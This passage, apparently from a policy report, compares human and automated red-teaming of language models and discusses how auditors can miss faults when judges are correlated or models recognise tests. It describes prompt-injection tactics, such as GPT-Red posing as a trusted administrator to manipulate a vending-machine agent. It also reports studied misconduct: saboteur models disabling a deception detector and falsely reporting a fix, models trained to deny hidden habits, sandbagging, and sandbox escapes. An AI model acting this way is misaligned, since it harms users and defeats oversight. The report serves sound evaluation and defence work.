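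People using automated attacks eventually solved the challenge in 69.5 per cent of cases, compared with 47.6 per cent for people using manual attacks. Each person's work on a challenge counted as one case, however many attempts it included. Fewer than 2 per cent of all attempts worked.

Automation here usually meant that a person had written a script to send many variations of an attack, so the study doesn't compare AI attackers with people. The researchers used the timing, number and content of the messages to infer whether each session was automated, without asking the users. They relied partly on two judge models, one of which classed 580 sessions as automated and the other 881. They accept that some sessions they counted as automated were probably manual.

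Cases that used automation averaged 472.5 attempts, while manual cases averaged 8. (Mulla and colleagues give these as averages per session, but they match the total of 214,271 attempts only as averages per case.) These averages work out to about 680 attempts for each challenge solved with automation and 17 for each one solved by hand.

Two examples show how extra attempts can help. One automated attacker tried to make a chatbot reveal a database table called "concessions". It failed 613 times, then succeeded with a request that misspelled the name as "confessions". Few people would have tried that many times. On another challenge, someone got the flag on the twelfth attempt by asking the model to write out the answer to a riddle.

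Users also chose whether to automate, and did so in only 347 cases, about 5 per cent of the total. People who can write a script and care enough to do it are probably better attackers than the 41.1 per cent of users who never solved a challenge, which makes automation look more useful than it is. But people also tended to solve easy challenges by hand within minutes and save their scripts for hard ones, which has the opposite effect. All nine people who solved one hard challenge, deeptweak, had used automation.

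More than half of the 347 cases mixed scripts with manual work, and the researchers counted all of these as automated. If someone's script failed and they then found the flag by hand, the case still counted as an automated success. The success rate was 76.9 per cent in the purely automated cases and 63.1 per cent in the mixed ones, perhaps because people combined methods when they struggled with a challenge. To measure what automation adds, researchers would have to randomly assign who may use a script.

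Crucible checks flags automatically, so judge error is not a problem. The study reports no outside check of how the researchers classified the sessions. Every challenge had a known goal, so the results do not measure the ability to find new kinds of fault.

### A contest that people won

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025), researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in an email, web page or other material that a model will read while working for someone else.

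In their original tests, most of the defences had attack success rates near zero, often because their designers had used a fixed list of old attacks. When the researchers adapted their attacks to each defence, the attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of them. Old attacks can also make a model with no added defence look safe. The standard attack in one test suite never worked on GPT-5 mini, but an automated search found working attacks in 75 per cent of cases.

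The team also held a contest with more than 500 entrants. The top scorer won $8,000, and the entrant with the shortest successful attack on each challenge won $200. The entrants did not know which model they were attacking or whether it had a defence. The automated method was a search in which Gemini 2.5 Pro repeatedly rewrote its most promising attacks, with up to 800 queries to the target per scenario. The entrants and the search attacked the same 29 scenarios, each of which combined a task, a target model and a defence.

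| Attacker | Share of the 29 scenarios broken |
|---|---|
| All entrants together | 100% |
| Best of the three entrants who tried all 29 | 75% |
| Automated search | 69% |
| The other two entrants who tried all 29 | Below 69% |

The first row compares hundreds of people with a single run of the search. The search's results varied a lot between runs, so the researchers expect that several runs would have broken more scenarios. The search did about as well as a committed individual entrant, but it had more information than the people did, because it received the detectors' confidence scores when it attacked defences that try to detect injections.

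The automated search would have easily beaten the average human entrant. Only 0.2 to 12 per cent of human submissions, depending on the target model, worked against a defence called Prompt Sandwiching, which repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Together, the entrants still found 178 successful attacks on it.

Nasr and colleagues checked the automated attacks by hand, and human judges ruled on appeals when the contest's scoring software made mistakes. The paper mentions no outside check. Most of the defences came from other groups, so the researchers had less reason to be lenient than a developer testing its own product. The goals were again fixed in advance. People were better at reaching listed goals in 2025, but they were compared with a general model that nobody had trained to attack.

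### GPT-Red and self-play

In July 2026, OpenAI published results for an attacker model that it had trained on a very large scale. Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, started with GPT-5.5 and trained it by self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. A round of training on prompt injections worked like this:

1. The software chose an ordinary task, such as a web search, and a target model to carry it out. It also chose a goal for the attack, such as making the target send private data to an outside address.
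2. GPT-Red could change one thing that the target would read, such as a single search result. It tried drafts on the target, saw what the target did and revised them.
3. GPT-Red submitted a final attack. The software gave no reward if the attack broke the rules, for example by changing something that a real attacker couldn't reach.
4. The software inserted the attack and let the target continue. GPT-Red earned a reward if the target did what the attack asked. The target earned one if it resisted and finished its task.
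5. Reinforcement learning updated both models.

As the targets learned to resist old attacks, GPT-Red had to find new ones. OpenAI had written in an earlier post that automated red-teamers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that didn't work. In early self-play runs with a single target, attackers likewise often settled on one narrow kind of attack, so OpenAI trained GPT-Red against many targets with different weaknesses. The training used roughly as much computing power as the reinforcement learning for one of the company's recent production models.

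To compare GPT-Red with people, OpenAI used scenarios from a public prompt-injection contest held in late 2025. It removed the human-written attacks and had GPT-Red write its own against GPT-5.1. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red had by far the highest average success rate. OpenAI says GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios and people in 13 per cent.

The gap is large, but the comparison was probably unequal. Wallace and colleagues describe the results as averages, which suggests that 13 per cent is the success rate of a typical human attack, not the share of scenarios that at least one person broke. In the contest that Nasr and colleagues ran, human attackers broke every scenario, although most of their submissions failed.

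GPT-Red could also practise on the target before it submitted an attack. GPT-5.5 without GPT-Red's training roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without practice, and did much better once it could test its drafts. Practice therefore accounts for part of GPT-Red's lead over people, and its training accounts for the rest. The scenarios were new to GPT-Red, but it may have encountered the target before, because OpenAI trained GPT-Red against a range of earlier models up to GPT-5.5. A fairer test would let the best contest entrants query the target as often as GPT-Red did.

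GPT-Red also succeeded against a real system. An AI agent built by the firm Andon Labs runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office, taking orders and setting prices. GPT-Red practised on a simulation, then got the real agent to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and cancel another customer's order. Its message contained false data indicating that it came from a trusted administrator. This is a good demonstration, but OpenAI doesn't report a person attempting the same three goals for comparison.

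Wallace and colleagues warn that their result doesn't mean GPT-Red is better than people at everything, because people may find new scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red doesn't cover. GPT-Red has also had less training on images, long conversations and jailbreaks than on other attacks. OpenAI built GPT-Red, ran the comparison and reported the result without mentioning an outside check.

OpenAI trained GPT-5.6 to resist GPT-Red's attacks, and GPT-Red succeeded less than 4 per cent of the time against it in the contest scenarios. GPT-5.6 may be robust, or it may only have learned to resist this particular attacker. When OpenAI tested it on classes of attack kept out of training, it resisted between just over half and 89 per cent of the attacks, depending on the class. It also resisted every human attack from the contest, but people had written those for earlier models. A new contest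 against GPT-5.6 would be much better evidence, because people could adapt their attacks to it.

Testing and training are hard to separate in OpenAI's GPT-Red project. OpenAI has used attacks from GPT-Red or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2, and it expects each more robust model to help train a stronger attacker. During a waiting period, OpenAI would hardly need the exemption to test a new model with the existing GPT-Red, but it would need the exemption to build a new GPT-Red from that model.

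### Anthropic's system and its bug bounties

In February 2026, Anthropic chose a tougher human standard. Its goal was to build an internal method for finding jailbreaks that could match or beat the combined results of everyone in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders for the faults they report. Anthropic was moderately confident that it could do this by January 2027. It completed the goal on 6 October 2026 and announced this on 19 October.

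Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) compares the automated red-teaming system with bug bounties, run between 20 April and 11 September, in which people attacked the classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Both were tested on three generations of classifier with the same eight questions. The system beat the best human entry on 23 of the 24 combinations of classifier and question, and matched it on the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties took weeks to months.

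Comparing against the best entry is a much better test than comparing against the average one, and both sides had the same targets and questions. But Anthropic hasn't disclosed how it scored the entries, so a winning jailbreak might have produced more detailed answers, worked more often or needed less effort to use. The company also hasn't said how many people took part, how many attempts each side made, how much computing power the system used or what feedback it got from the classifiers.

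It is also unclear whether the system learned from the human entries. The bounties closed more than three weeks before Anthropic completed the goal, so the system could have had access to them. A system that slightly improved the best human jailbreak would win nearly every comparison, but it would still need people to find the original jailbreaks.

A system can beat the best human entry on every question without finding everything that people found. Suppose people find five ways past a classifier, and the system finds a sixth that gives better answers. The system wins, but a developer that fixed only that weakness would leave the other five open. The 24 results also aren't independent, because one good technique might work on several questions and more than one classifier.

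Anthropic judged the results itself and has not reported an outside check. Its original goal covered both chemical and biological weapons, while the comparison covers only biological ones. The company plans to publish a longer account, but it has a good reason to leave out the jailbreaks, which could help attackers. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) already omits some details for that reason. An embedded evaluator could read the entries, rescore them blind and publish only the totals.

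If the timing is right, a two-day test would fit easily into a 14-day waiting period, unlike a bounty that runs for months. However, Anthropic doesn't specify whether the 24 to 48 hours covered all the combinations or each one. If each took two days and the system attacked them one after another, the full set would take 48 days.

Human testing on this scale takes a lot of work. Anthropic estimates that 183 people in an earlier bug bounty spent more than 3,000 hours over two months, or about 16 hours each, trying to get ten forbidden questions past a prototype classifier. Bounties can still be cheap for the developer, which pays only for successes, but they can't be sped up much.

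### Faults that nobody listed

The attackers in all four comparisons were given their goals. An attacker with a fixed goal can still discover a new technique. GPT-Red, for example, learned to write text that looked like the target's own reasoning, which the target then followed. Wallace and colleagues believed the technique was new when they found it, although other researchers discovered it at about the same time. But its goals, such as stealing data, were old. Finding a new kind of fault means noticing harmful behaviour that nobody had asked about, such as a homework tutor flattering children into staying online all night.

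People sometimes make such discoveries by combining different kinds of expertise. According to OpenAI, CAISI, a US government centre that tests AI, found conventional software flaws in one of OpenAI's agent products. The testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then got past the product's protections by combining them with an attack that hijacks the agent. GPT-Red would have had little practice at combining attacks in this way, because its training rules let it change only a search result, a few files or something similar.

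AI models may still be capable of open-ended discovery. The agents that reached Hugging Face in July 2026 exploited unknown software flaws without anybody asking them to. Automated red teams may report few new kinds of fault mainly because their developers reward them for reaching listed goals. Nobody has properly tested whether people are better at open-ended discovery, and none of the four comparisons shows that they are.

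Some harms are also hard to recognise. At the DEF CON event in 2024, participants tested one model and reported behaviour that significantly violated its model card, which describes how the model should behave. They had to show that a prompt was likely to produce the bad output again, because a single bad reply might be chance. CSET found that software was useful for this repetition but couldn't decide which faults to look for. The researchers also noted that people often disagree or are uncertain about what counts as harm.

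Software has improved since then, and OpenAI has used models to suggest goals for attacks, such as getting advice on stealing a car. These suggestions are most useful for harms that are already familiar. Context is harder for software to judge. The same joke about an ethnic group might be rude in one country and an incitement to violence in another during an election. Somebody who knows the local politics may see the difference at once, while a judge model with a general rubric might give both the same mark. No automated system competed at DEF CON, so the event is evidence of what red-teaming involves, but not of whether people or software do it better.

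A tester could measure discovery directly by giving people and an automated system the same model, the same time and an open instruction to find faults. Specialists who didn't know where each report came from would then sort the reports into distinct faults. The overlap gives a rough estimate of how many faults both sides missed. Suppose that the people find 20 faults, the system finds 30, and 10 are on both lists. The people found a third of the system's faults. If they also found a third of all the faults there are, the total is

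20 × 30 / 10 = 60

and the two sides together have found 40 of them. Ecologists use the same method to estimate the size of animal populations. It assumes that the two searches are independent and that all faults are equally easy to find. In practice, hard faults tend to escape both sides, so the true total is probably higher than 60.

### Dividing the work

When the goals are listed in advance, a good automated red team probably now finds working attacks faster than people do, and may find better ones. The best evidence comes from two developers' reports on their own systems, so before relying on it, a tester should repeat the comparison on a few of its own scenarios, using skilled people with the same access as the automated system. During a short waiting period, people's time is better spent choosing the goals, exploring the model without a list, and judging harms that depend on context.

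| Method | What it finds well | What it misses | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open contest or bug bounty | Many different attacks on listed goals, including some from rare experts | Faults outside the contest's rules | Weeks or months; $55,000 in prizes in one case, over 3,000 hours of work in another |
| Specialists with deep access | Harms that depend on context, and combinations of different flaws | Rare failures that take thousands of attempts to appear | High pay for scarce people, and staff time to support them |
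| People using scripts | Variations on an idea that somebody already has | Attacks that need a different idea | Programming time, and hundreds of attempts per challenge on Crucible |
| Untrained attacker model with a search | Working attacks on listed goals, including ones that old test sets miss | Nearly a third of the scenarios that people broke in 2025, and goals nobody listed | Up to 800 queries per scenario in the 2025 comparison |
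| Attacker model trained by self-play | Difficult attacks on listed goals, sometimes with new techniques | Goals nobody listed, and possibly kinds of attack that were rare in its training | For GPT-Red, as much computing power as a large reinforcement learning run, though the attacker is reusable |

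## When a model tests itself or a close relative

Developers often test their models with other models of their own. OpenAI uses GPT-Red to attack its other models, and Anthropic uses existing Claude models to assess new ones. A tester with the same training data, training methods and values as its target may overlook the faults they share. For example, if human raters preferred confident answers during both models' training, the target may state wrong answers confidently and the tester may mark them correct.

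For the same reason, a second tester from the same family adds less than a developer might expect.

### What a second checker adds

Suppose a judge model misses 10 per cent of faults, and the developer adds a second judge that also misses 10 per cent. A fault gets through only if both judges miss it. If their misses are independent, that happens to 1 per cent of faults (10 per cent of 10 per cent).

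Judges that resemble each other will tend to miss the same faults. Write *m* for each judge's miss rate and ρ for the correlation between their misses. The share of faults that both miss is

*m*² + ρ*m*(1 − *m*)

The first term is the share of faults that two independent judges would both miss. The second, the covariance, is the extra share that both miss because they are alike. With *m* at 0.1 and ρ at 0.5, the pair misses 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.09 = 0.055, or 5.5 per cent of faults. The second judge therefore catches only 45 per cent of what the first one missed, instead of the 90 per cent it would catch if their errors were independent.

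If the judges have different miss rates, *m*₁ and *m*₂, the formula becomes

*m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

The table shows the share of faults that both judges miss when the first judge misses 10 per cent.

| Second judge's miss rate | Correlation 0 | Correlation 0.2 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 2.8% | 5.5% |
| 20% | 2.0% | 4.4% | 8.0% |
| 30% | 3.0% | 5.7% | 9.9% |

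Adding a weaker judge can catch more faults than adding a stronger one, if the weaker judge is different enough from the first. A second judge that misses 20 per cent of faults, and whose misses have a correlation of 0.2 with the first judge's, leaves 4.4 per cent undetected, while one that misses 10 per cent with a correlation of 0.5 leaves 5.5 per cent. But a judge that is both weak and similar to the first (bottom right) adds almost nothing.

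A tester can estimate the correlation between two judges' misses by giving both judges the same known faults. Suppose there are 200 faults and each judge misses 20. If the misses are independent, both judges will miss about two of the same faults. If they miss 11 of the same faults, the estimated correlation is about 0.5, though with so few shared misses the true value could easily be 0.3 or 0.7.

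*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a similar measure for exam questions: the number of times two models give the same wrong answer, divided by the number of times at least one of them is wrong. Each model answers every question five times, and the measure uses all 25 pairs of answers, so a single unlucky answer has little effect on the result. In the example with 200 faults, the measure would be 2 out of 38 (5 per cent) for the independent judges and 11 out of 29 (38 per cent) for the similar ones.

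### Judges that prefer their own family's answers

A model that rates its own answers above a weaker model's may be right. Researchers therefore need another measure of quality before they can call the preference a bias.

*Play Favorites* (2025) estimates how much a judge favours its own answers after accounting for their quality. GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than quality explained, and Claude and GPT judges also favoured other models in their families. Two weaker Claude models showed almost no preference for their own answers, and Llama 3 8B scored its own too low. The bias was small, about the size of a 0.02 score difference between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o. It could reverse the ranking of two closely matched models but would be unlikely to hide a large difference.

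Other studies measure a judge's bias towards its own or its family's answers by comparing its ratings with those of other judges. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge preferred its family's answers 3.8 per cent more often than the other judges did, and a Llama judge 2.6 per cent more often. A Qwen judge preferred its family's answers 2.8 per cent less often. *UDA* (2025) found a much wider range on a public set of questions, with judges rating their own answers from 38 per cent lower to 90 per cent higher than other judges did. This method can't detect a preference that all the judges share. It can also make an unusually good judge look biased, because a judge that disagrees with the others may be right.

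Judges that handle images also show this preference. All the models in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) favoured their own answers to some extent, and nine of the 12 ratings that Qwen-based models gave to one another were higher than expected.

Anthropic used a simpler method, according to *Section 4b*, a third party's summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The company kept the transcript the same and tested whether Claude models scored it more favourably when told that Claude had written it. The effect was under 0.2 points on a ten-point scale for Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and larger for the older Haiku 4.5. Quality can't explain the effect because the transcript is the same, but the test doesn't measure whether a judge favours text that reads like its own when it doesn't know who wrote it. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) treats writing style and late-stage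 training data as possible causes of the preference. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) tests familiarity more directly, by recording how probable the judge finds the words of each answer and checking whether this explains its preference for models in its own family.

Most of these studies measured which answers judges prefer, but a safety test depends on which faults they miss. A judge could slightly prefer its own family's prose and still catch every phishing email. Still, the preference is a good reason to measure the miss rate separately for the judge's own family. The tester could take 100 harmful replies, have a model from the judge's family and a model from another family each rewrite all of them in its own style, and ask people to confirm that the harm is unchanged. If the judge misses ten in the other family's style and 15 in its own, the five extra misses are due to style alone.

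### Models that make the same mistakes

Two judges can share errors even if neither favours any model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. Among 349 models, this happened 6.6 percentage points more often if the same company had made both, and 7.6 points more often if they had the same architecture. In another dataset, of 71 models, the effect of a shared company was only 2.2 points. Two closely related Llama models agreed on 97 per cent of the questions that both got wrong.

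More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when their makers and architectures differed. If that still holds for frontier models, the best judges will tend to make similar mistakes, and switching to another company's model will remove only part of the overlap.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) gives a more pessimistic picture. GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini come from three different companies, but when they made forecasts on 568 questions, the correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, with an average of 0.77. The paper puts the usual figure for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3. If two judges each missed 10 per cent of faults, and their misses had a correlation of 0.77, 7.9 per cent of faults would get past both.

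That calculation probably exaggerates the problem. When something unlikely happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, which raises the correlation even if they reason independently. The human figure also comes from earlier research, in which people may have faced easier or less surprising questions.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with several Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model both got a question wrong, they often chose the same wrong answer and were confident about it. The sample was tiny and the result was not statistically significant, but it's a reason not to treat confidence as a sign that a shared verdict is correct.

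Some of these shared errors may come from the questions. If the answer key is wrong, every good model will appear to make the same mistake. An unclear rubric can also cause shared errors among judges in a safety test, and adding a different model won't fix them. Errors on exam questions and forecasts are also only a rough guide to missed safety faults, so the tester still needs to run both judges on known faults.

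### Models that report faults, or fail to

The easiest way to have a model evaluate itself is to ask it what is wrong with it. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained models to have hidden bad habits, such as flattering every user or subtly favouring Russia in discussions of policy. The models often admitted the habit when asked. After the researchers trained them not to admit it, they rarely did, although they still had the habit.

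An admission is therefore a useful lead, but a denial is very weak evidence that a model has no fault. Ordinary training could also teach a model to deny a fault, if people rated the denials highly. And a model may not know about a fault that developed by accident.

Models can also misreport what other models do. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage Anthropic's work. When asked to repair a crashing program that searched AI outputs for signs of deception, one version emptied the program's lists of warning signs, so that it would have passed everything, and reported that it was fixed. One of the two comparison models without sabotage training also gave a clearly false and misleading report while acting as a monitor. This happened in a single transcript, but it shows that a tester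 can misreport without planning to.

These experiments don't show whether a model with a fault would hide the same fault in a copy of itself. A reader commenting on Anthropic's work on auditing agents suggested testing this directly by having models with planted faults audit their own copies. Researchers could compare these auditors with equally capable ones that lack the fault. If the faulty auditors reported the fault much less often, that would be good evidence of a shared blind spot or of concealment. Either would be a reason to keep such a model from auditing its relatives.

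In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) test whether a model sabotages safety research when placed as a research assistant in a simulated AI company. A developer could require a new model to pass a similar test, run by outsiders, before using it to audit anything.

### Audits of models with planted faults

Nobody can calculate an auditor's miss rate on an ordinary model, because nobody has a complete list of the model's faults. Researchers get around this by planting a fault. They train a model to misbehave in a particular way, then have an auditor who doesn't know what the fault is try to find it. Repeating this with many faults gives a miss rate. The researchers should also include some models without planted faults, to measure false alarms.

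Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) used this design with human auditors. They taught a model about errors in reward models, which score answers during training, and then trained it to exploit some of those errors. The model also exploited errors that the training had not rewarded, so it had acquired a general hidden objective. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

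People can play such a game only once, because afterwards they know the answer. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (2025), Anthropic therefore replaced the teams with AI agents. An investigator agent with tools for reading the model's internals and searching its training data found the hidden objective in 13 per cent of runs. It tended to fixate on its first idea. When the researchers ran many agents in parallel and combined their findings, the success rate rose to 42 per cent.

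If four independent agents each had a 13 per cent chance of success, at least one would succeed 43 per cent of the time. Running many copies of one model therefore achieved about as much as running four independent agents would, if somebody could recognise the right answer among the four. The copies probably follow many of the same false leads, though the step that combined their findings may also have discarded some correct findings.

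A second agent built tests for a behaviour that the researchers had described to it. In 88 per cent of runs, its test separated models with the behaviour from those without it, but checking for a known fault is much easier than finding an unknown one. A third agent held hundreds of conversations with each model and found seven of ten planted behaviours, but people had to read the transcripts it picked out. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic unveils auditing agents to test for AI misalignment*, the agents had trouble with research sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does poor research, and with a model that faked solutions to programming problems. Both faults are dangerous in a model that helps with safety research.

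*AuditBench* is larger. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B using each of four training recipes, which gave them 56 models. The auditor, a small model called Claude Haiku 4.5, investigated each target 16 times with each set of tools. A run counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten final guesses was right.

The auditor succeeded in 35.5 per cent of runs with an ordinary chat window and 58 per cent with the best tool. That tool used another model to write many opening passages, had the target continue them as plain text, and gave the auditor all the results. Tools that read or altered the target's internals generally did worse than the best tool.

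In a test closer to a real pre-release audit, Treutlein and colleagues ran Anthropic's usual auditing agent on the three saboteurs and the two comparison models, producing about 2,100 transcripts. A researcher who plays the same role in the company's real audits then had two hours to identify the saboteurs.

| Planted fault | Auditor | Found |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden objective | Four teams of people | By 3 of 4 teams |
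| The same objective | One agent | In 13% of runs |
| The same objective | Many agents, with findings combined | In 42% of attempts |
| Ten behaviours | Agent, with people reading its transcripts | 7 of 10 |
| 14 behaviours, 56 models | One agent with a chat window | In 35.5% of runs |
| 14 behaviours, 56 models | One agent with the best tool | In 58% of runs |
| Sabotage, three models | Agent alone | 1 of 3 |
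| Sabotage, three models | Agent and one person | 3 of 3 |

The agent had nearly always flagged the sabotage in its notes on individual transcripts. But the sabotage did not show up in the overall report or the average scores, because even the comparison models misbehaved fairly often. The researcher found it by reading the transcripts with the highest scores for concerning behaviour. A developer that reads only the summary of an automated audit could therefore miss a fault that the auditor found.

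False alarms are harder to assess. The researcher gave both comparison models less than a 50 per cent chance of being saboteurs, which is encouraging, but two is a very small sample. All 56 models in *AuditBench* had a planted fault, so it can't measure how often an auditor would accuse a sound model. Allowing ten guesses also makes the auditor look better than it would in practice, where somebody would have to investigate the wrong guesses too.

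### Whether planted faults resemble natural ones

Planted faults may be easier to find because researchers usually add them through brief, narrow training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that such training changes a small part of a model in ways that are easy to read. A natural fault may develop gradually over months of training and be mixed with useful behaviour. The auditor in *AuditBench* also knew that there was a fault to find, while an auditor of a real model might give up after a few uneventful conversations. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026) found in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources* that audit conversations rarely pass for real use. A fault that appears only in real work may therefore never show up in an audit.

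On the other hand, researchers can make planted faults unusually hard to find. Few developers would deliberately train a model to deny its faults, as Sheshadri and colleagues did. Natural faults may also appear in many situations, giving an auditor more chances to notice them. The saboteurs, however, were easier to catch than a competent saboteur would be, because nobody had trained them to hide what they were doing.

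*AuditBench* planted the same 14 behaviours with each of four training recipes, and comparing the recipes gives the best evidence on this. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3 per cent of runs on models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it and had the milder training against confessing it. It succeeded in only 22.2 per cent on models that had learned from examples of the behaviour and had the stronger training. On the second group, no tool beat the plain chat window by more than 2.1 percentage points.

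So the miss rate depends heavily on how the fault got into the model, and nobody knows which method of planting faults produces ones most like those that arise naturally. A developer deciding how far to trust an audit that finds no faults should use the miss rate for the method whose faults are hardest to find. On *AuditBench*, this would mean assuming that a single run misses nearly four faults in five. Stronger auditors than Haiku 4.5 would probably do better, but a developer should show this with its own planted faults.

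### Developers' own models in system cards

Anthropic's system cards, the reports it publishes about new models, rely heavily on an automated audit. *Automated Behavioral Audit*, another third-party summary, describes 2,300 sessions per model, based on about 1,150 scenarios written by people. One model plays the users and tools in each scenario, and a separate judge model scores the target on about 30 kinds of behaviour. At least two of these cards also include Claude's own review of the alignment assessment. Claude's agreement adds very little to the assessment's credibility, though people can check any omissions that Claude points out.

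*Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* objects that the evaluators come largely from one model family, so their agreement may reflect shared assumptions. It argues that some of the conclusions are too confident, not that Opus 4.8 is unsafe. The objection seems right, and it applies to rankings too. Anthropic calls Opus 5 its most aligned model to date on the automated audit. If every Claude model had the same fault and the Claude-based auditor couldn't detect it, the fault wouldn't change the ranking.

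Anthropic has since raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 attributes the change to recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, which were not part of the audit. Most of the unsanctioned actions in AISI's runs came from Mythos 5, so outsiders had found alarming behaviour in a model that Anthropic had already audited and released.

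Outside testers have often examined something other than alignment. The Mythos 5.1 card says METR's findings were consistent with Anthropic's, but those findings were about how much the model can speed up AI research. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports similar outside agreement, again about research ability.

According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Anthropic again rated the risk of unsafe behaviour as low. In its own tests, Anthropic put models in a deliberately weakened sandbox and gave them mostly tasks they could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1 per cent of more than 1,800 scenarios, compared with 39 per cent for Mythos 5.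 Testers can check computer logs to see whether a model used a credential, so this kind of result needn't depend on a related model's opinion. But Mythos 5.2 suspected more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, which makes the improvement harder to interpret.

Even on research ability, not everybody accepted Anthropic's conclusion. The card for Mythos 5.2 says that using the model does not double the pace of the company's AI research, which would have crossed one of its risk thresholds. The blogger thezvi, an outsider with no stake in the release, read the same numbers more cautiously. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* points out that the estimate was 1.88 times, with a range of 1.62 to 2.28, which does not rule out a doubling. The day after the release, Anthropic disclosed that it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models.

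### Choosing a different checker

The developer could use another company's model as the second checker. In 2025, Anthropic ran its auditing agent on OpenAI's models as well as its own. It found no model from either company egregiously misaligned, though all of them behaved in concerning ways in some simulated tests. The models were already public, which made the exchange easier. A company would be more reluctant to give a competitor access to an unreleased model, but an embedded evaluator could use the competitor's public model to test it on the developer's premises. The forecasting results suggest that the two models would still share some errors.

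An older, cleared model from the same developer is easier to arrange, and under a rule like Anthropic's it doesn't need the exemption. It is probably more like the new model than a competitor's model would be, but it is still a sensible choice for routine grading, where the developer can easily measure its miss rate.

A mixed panel works only if its members are different and the voting rule is right. Suppose that three judges each miss 10 per cent of faults and the majority decides. If they are independent, the panel misses 2.8 per cent. If two of them are close relatives that always miss the same faults, they outvote the third, and the panel misses 10 per cent, the same as a single judge. If one flag is enough, that panel misses only 1 per cent, provided that the third judge is independent of the relatives. This rule also causes more false alarms. If each judge wrongly flags 3 per cent of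 harmless replies and the relatives always flag the same ones, the panel will flag about 6 per cent.

Using different methods can help, as can using different models. In *AuditBench*, the auditor with a chat window found a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but found a habit of giving in to users in only 17. When it could also read summaries of conversations that Petri, another auditing agent, had held with the target, it found the concern for animal welfare in 37 runs and the habit of giving in to users in 41. Its overall success rate fell from 35.5 to 30.9 per cent, partly because it followed Petri's leads instead of exploring for itself. It would be better to run the two audits separately, then combine their findings.

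Human review of a random sample doesn't depend on any model's opinion, so it can reveal a whole class of faults that every judge misses, but it is poor at finding rare faults. If 100 of 10,000 replies contain a fault and two judges with a correlation of 0.5 let five or six through, a random sample of 300 passed replies has only about a one-in-six chance of including any of them. People should therefore also read the transcripts that the auditor scored as most concerning, which is how the researcher caught the saboteurs.

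| Second checker | Overlap with the new model's errors | Main weakness | Needs the exemption? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another copy of the new model | Very high | A clean result adds almost nothing | Yes |
| Older cleared model from the same developer | Probably high | May miss faults that need a stronger model | No |
| Another developer's model | Lower, but possibly still large | Hard to arrange before release | No, unless it is in a waiting period of its own |
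| Mixed panel | Depends on its members | Relatives can outvote the outsider | Only if a new model is on it |
| People reading a random sample | Probably lowest | Rarely includes rare faults | No |

To check for a dangerous kind of fault, the developer should use another company's model and people who read both samples. If two checkers come from the same family and nobody has measured the correlation between their misses, a reader should count their two passes as one.

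## When the tested model recognises the test

Even independent checkers can pass a faulty model if it behaves better in tests than in ordinary use. Frontier models often recognise when they are being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Suppose a coding agent always asks before deleting files when it suspects a test, but deletes a real customer's files without asking. The judges could grade every transcript correctly and the developer would still be wrong about how the agent treats customers.

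Automated tests can give the tested model many clues that it is in a test, because other models generate much of what it sees. In a simulated office, one model may generate the emails, the files and the replies from software tools. If the payroll lists 40 employees and the staff directory lists 35, the tested model may recognise that the office isn't real.

OpenAI acknowledged the problem on 3 December 2026 in *How we measure alignment*. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the company finds that each generation of its models detects tests more easily. The clues include synthetic data, inconsistent replies from tools, and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. A developer that reruns an old test on a new model may therefore see fewer faults partly because the new model is better at spotting the test. Infobae,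 citing The Decoder, also reports that AISI has warned UK lawmakers that oversight of AI systems is improving too slowly to keep up with them.

Three findings are easy to confuse. A model may write in its reasoning that it seems to be in a test. Researchers may find signs of recognition in the model's internal activity even when it wrote nothing about being tested. Or they may show that recognition changed what the model did, which usually takes an experiment.

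### Recognition that a model states

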